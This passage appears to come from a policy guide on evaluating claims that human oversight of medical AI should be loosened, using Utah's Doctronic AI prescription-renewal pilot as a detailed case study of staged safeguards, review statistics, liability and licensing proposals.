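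A concession can be useful evidence when the speaker doesn't profit from it. The Radiological Society of North America gained nothing obvious by agreeing with the industry about updates to cleared models, so that concession is better evidence than the rest of its comment on Harrison.ai's petition. The American College of Radiology conceded that studies with radiologists might be less important if only qualified readers used the software, but it gave up less, because that condition would also protect its members' work.

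## How can a regulator or researcher test such an argument?

A regulator who has decided how far to trust a speaker still has to find out whether the claim is true. The eight steps below can be used to test claims from a company that wants to loosen a control, or from a union or doctors' association that wants to keep one.

1. Name the exact control that the speaker wants to loosen. Ask for the section of the law and the wording that should replace it. "Outdated red tape" is a poor answer, because nobody can estimate the effect of removing it.
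2. Write out the argument's four premises, from the harm people suffer now to the balance of harms, and ask the speaker to correct the list. A poor submission has ten pages on the present harm and one sentence on how the control adds to it.
3. Find the evidence for each premise. Ask for the full study, its original plan and any other studies the company ran on the same question. A vendor answers poorly if it proves that its tool is accurate and treats this as proof that review is slow.
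4. Check the comparison. Ask for real outcomes, such as hospital admissions, among people like the future users, and compare them with the best alternative those people have. A comparison with no treatment is poor if patients could easily phone a nurse.
5. Ask who bears the errors. The speaker should list who could get hurt and who would pay. An average is a poor answer, because total errors can fall while they rise for one group, such as patients who speak little English.
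6. Ask whether a narrower change would secure the benefit. The speaker should estimate how much of it would remain under the mildest alternative. Someone who discusses only the present rule and its abolition hasn't answered.
7. Record the interests of everyone who gives evidence, including objectors and the regulator's own advisers. Ask what each would gain or lose from this decision. A list of forty small payments is almost as unhelpful as no list.
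8. State in advance what result would change the decision. Both sides should name a number and a date. "We will monitor the situation closely" commits nobody to anything.

Interests come late in the list because people who find a conflict early are tempted to stop there.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewals for Utah residents through the sandbox. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

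Doctronic argues that this gives patients better access to medicine. It wrote in its proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. It added that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient anyway. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle blames missed medication for "125,000 preventable deaths" a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

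Thirty percent of 125,000 is 37,500, but Pavelle's examples of friction include medicine that patients can't afford, a problem that renewing a prescription doesn't fix. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses the same estimate but describes the deaths only as associated with missed medication. People who skip their medicine may also be poorer or sicker in other ways. The estimate points to a serious problem but doesn't show how many people die because a prescription ran out.

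Doctronic's evidence about its AI has a similar gap. The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division will not act against the company for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided. Mello (2026) points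 out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that this protection lasts only while Doctronic keeps to the contract. The agreement also excuses the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The access argument explains why Doctronic wants to renew prescriptions without a licence, but it doesn't explain how excusing the company from keeping records would get patients their medicine sooner.

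The safeguards become lighter in stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor had to approve each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would review only 5% to 10% of decisions each month. The AI may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a doctor.

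The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened these terms, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals before it can move to the next stage. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### Doctors' objections and the alternatives

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April the board asked the state to suspend it, warning that patients who renew without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That was a good reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later stages, in which the AI acts before a doctor reviews its decision. Public Citizen (2026), a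 consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Occasional review isn't necessarily worse, and Nicholson Price's proposal to audit random samples relies on it.

The office handled the comparison with existing care well. Critics complained that the AI could decide without seeing a patient's full health record. The office replied in its memorandum that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and doctors in ordinary clinics often work through a queue of requests with little review of each.

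But the office conceded that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face, and that missing lab results matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's AI deals with. It decided against requiring full records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and write down the reasons of any who decline.

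The memorandum does not account for the $39 video visits with a doctor that Doctronic already offered. The company had more than 100 doctors in Utah. If most users would otherwise have booked such a visit, the AI saves them money and time but prevents few missed doses. Narrower changes might also help. Doctors could renew more prescriptions for a year at a time, which could save them two hours a day, according to an AMA article that Doctronic cites. The state could keep the first stage permanently, with the AI doing the paperwork and a doctor approving the result.

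Others besides Doctronic have an interest in the outcome. An office that exists partly to foster innovation would like its first medical pilot to succeed, even though the department says it has no financial stake in any company. The advisers listed in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* include a partner in a venture capital firm, but also Michelle Mello, who has criticized the pilot in print. Her inclusion makes the panel better than one made up only of enthusiasts.

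### What the results can and can't show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would hold back about 65 of the renewals that the AI recommended and consider about 87 of its referrals unnecessary.

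A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all renewals, Fierce Healthcare reports. That figure doesn't show how often the doctors agree, because only questioned renewals got a second opinion, which could only raise the approval rate. Two doctors who each questioned 9% of renewals at random would both question less than 1% of them. These two doctors both questioned about 3%, which suggests that some of those renewals had a real problem. To measure how often doctors agree, the office would also need second opinions on renewals that the first doctor had approved.

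Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since started an independent review. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor had checked every renewal. Even without those checks, it would be weak evidence, because a low rate of serious harm can go unseen in a small group of patients. If 250 patients renew a drug and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 / 250, by the reasoning used earlier for deaths in self-driving cars). With no serious harm among 1,250 patients, it could still be 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000.

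| Premise | What the pilot can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients miss medicine because renewals are hard to get | Why users came to the service | How many people who don't use it go without |
| AI renewals reduce missed medicine | Whether users collect their refills | Whether they would have got them elsewhere |
| The doctor's approval delays renewals | How long users wait with and without it | How long patients wait at ordinary clinics |
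| Removing approval prevents more harm than it causes | How often the AI makes common mistakes | Rare injuries, and those that nobody reports |

The pilot also can't settle how many missed doses the state should accept to prevent one injury from an AI's mistake, because that is a moral question.

The office could learn more from the pilot with two changes. The agreement lists the time from request to renewal as a measure only in the third stage, when doctors no longer approve anything in advance. If the office recorded it from the start, it could see how much sooner patients get their medicine without the doctor's approval. If the difference is ten minutes, the access argument supports using the AI but not removing the doctor's approval. The office could also choose at random which drug groups move to the second stage first, and compare them with the groups still waiting. Without a comparison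 group, it can't correct for the kind of people who choose to use the pilot, a problem it acknowledges.

The office postponed most measures of benefit until it knew more about safety. That protects patients, but it means the office could stop requiring the doctor's approval before it has evidence of the benefit that justified the waiver.

The agreement also sets no score that the AI must reach at each stage. A later Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, has a pass mark. Before doctors stop approving each prescription in advance, they must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not have missed any condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91% would fail the 95% standard and its 97% would pass, so officials who chose the measure after seeing the results could pass or fail the AI as they wished.

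### Five ways to turn a claim into evidence

Regulators have several instruments for gathering such evidence, and Utah's pilot combines most of them.

| Instrument | Evidence it can produce | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Results from real use without the rule | Patients take some risk, and officials must supervise each company | The temporary waiver becomes permanent |
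| Staged approval | Results on a small scale before a larger one | A good product reaches most people later | Companies advance by volume, whatever the results |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Rare harms that a trial would miss | Time to write and read reports | Nobody connects the harm with the AI |
| Expiry date | A new decision based on newer evidence | Companies and patients can't plan ahead | Officials renew out of habit, or a good program lapses |
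| Licence for clinical AI | Exam scores, then results from supervised work | A new agency, and fees for developers | The exam tests what AI already does well |

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) recommends sandboxes to find problems before full release, and fixed conditions under which a person must take over. Several of its authors disclose ties to drug or diagnostics companies.

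A waiver can outlast its original purpose. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months and allows a single extension of up to 12 more, but the office's answers to the public mention up to two extensions. After three years, thousands of patients might depend on the service, and ending it would interrupt their treatment. The company could then use the access argument again, citing a harm that the waiver had created. An expiry date is more credible if the state plans from the start how to return patients to ordinary prescribers. The old rule should also come back automatically unless the office publishes results that meet a pass mark.

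There is also pressure to expand. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. A second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Separate agreements for each use reduce this danger if officials have time to read them.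 The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

Incident reports are easy to collect, but Doctronic has to report only the injuries it learns about. A patient who has a stroke after the AI renews the wrong drug may go to a hospital and never tell the company. Officials could find more of these cases by matching renewals with hospital records. The care pathway pilots have a stronger rule. Companies must report a severe injury within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

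### Licensing AI like a doctor

Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter disagree about how much doctors add to good AI, but in April 2026 they and Alon Bergman proposed in JAMA that the US government license autonomous clinical AI. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that an AI would first have to at least match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as doctors do in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases.

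A successful AI would get a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed. At a rural clinic, for instance, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences, and states would have to accept them.

The exam is the weakest part. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that AI does very well on medical exams but is much worse at admitting uncertainty or knowing when to ask for help. An unsupervised AI has to do both. The period of supervised work would test these skills better, especially if reviewers also examined cases that the AI considered easy.

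Human licences also assume that the holder stays much the same, but a company can replace its model overnight. The licensing office would have to decide which updates require a new test, a problem that the FDA's change control plans already address. Fees from developers would pay for reviewers but could make the office dependent on the industry. Even so, the proposal offers companies a way to remove the doctor's check by producing evidence, which would give officials much better grounds for a decision than a forecast.

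### Liability as a test of confidence

A company that asks to remove a human check should be willing to take responsibility for the errors. Doctronic originally stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected in May 2026 and asked for changes. It now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Doctronic's agreement had always preserved patients' right to sue, but Mello considered the contract unclear about the company's accountability.

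An invented example shows why the limit on damages matters. Suppose one company's AI seriously injures one patient in 100,000 renewals, another's injures one in 10,000, and a typical injury costs $500,000. Full liability would cost the safer company $5 per renewal and the other $50. If renewals sold for $10, only the safer company could afford to accept full liability. If damages were limited to $200 per injury, liability would cost the companies 0.2 cents and 2 cents per renewal. Both could accept it, so the regulator couldn't tell from their acceptance which AI was safer.

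The test is less informative if injured patients rarely win. If only one in ten receives compensation, the costs fall to 50 cents and $5, and both companies can afford to accept liability. A founder who overestimates the product will accept it too, and a company with little money may accept it because it has little to lose in a bankruptcy. Self-insurance is therefore much weaker evidence from a new company than from a rich one. A policy from an outside insurer is better evidence, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. A regulator could ask what the insurer charges and whether the price would rise once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

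Courts can make it easier for patients to prove their case. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that judges in England may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. This would put a company at a disadvantage if it couldn't produce its AI's records. Berz also argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow an AI that is more accurate on average. This partly answers the worry that doctors will defer to AI out of fear of lawsuits. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of clearly superior machines in some kinds of diagnosis.

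The test is harder to apply in Utah because a doctor's name appears on each renewal. According to the office, this doctor remains responsible for the patient's care and subject to the usual licensing standards. But the agreement protects the doctor from discipline for relying on the AI without speaking to the patient. An injured patient can still sue, though the doctor whom the state holds responsible may never have seen the case. Officials should ask whether Doctronic would pay any damages awarded against that doctor. If it wouldn't, the doctor is still liable even though the company has removed the doctor's check.

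### How to study the rhetoric itself

Researchers may also want to know how often companies make ethical arguments against oversight, and to whom. They should decide which documents to include before reading them, for example every comment on a list of proposed rules and every press release the same organizations issued over two years. If they start from quotations that caught their attention, they will find the pattern they expected. They should also include documents from organizations that want more oversight, and documents with no moral argument. Without both, they can't tell whether companies use moral language more than their opponents do.

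The researchers then write a codebook that defines each frame and gives examples. "Rural patients wait months for a scan" might be coded as an access frame, and "delay costs lives" as a safety frame. The codebook should include a rule on whether one paragraph can have both frames. Coders should also record the request in each document, because the same moral language can support different requests.

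Two people should code the same sample independently, without seeing who wrote each text. The share of cases in which they agree can mislead, because coders often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 80% of paragraphs as safety arguments, and they agree on 84%. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which most researchers would consider too low to rely on. The coders would need clearer definitions before continuing. A language model can code thousands of documents, but researchers have to compare its results with a sample coded by hand, as Tran and colleagues did for citations.

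Comparing what one organization tells different audiences can reveal more than counting frames. Doctronic told Utah that its AI would perform the renewal work that physicians now do, but told users in its terms that no doctor-patient relationship existed. Officials' statements vary too. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quoted its director praising "a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI". In April, the department told the medical board that it does "not promote any private company". Different people may have written these texts for different legal purposes, so the contrast justifies asking questions but doesn't prove dishonesty.

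Coding a statement's moral frame does not reveal the writer's motive. "Rural patients are waiting" gets the same code whether the writer is a worried nurse, a founder who believes it or a lobbyist who doesn't. Researchers can learn a little more from cases in which an organization's interests change. If radiology companies usually stopped complaining about the FDA's delays once their own products had clearance, their interests would probably be affecting what they said. Researchers still couldn't tell whether the companies had been insincere or had stopped thinking about patients waiting for another company's product.
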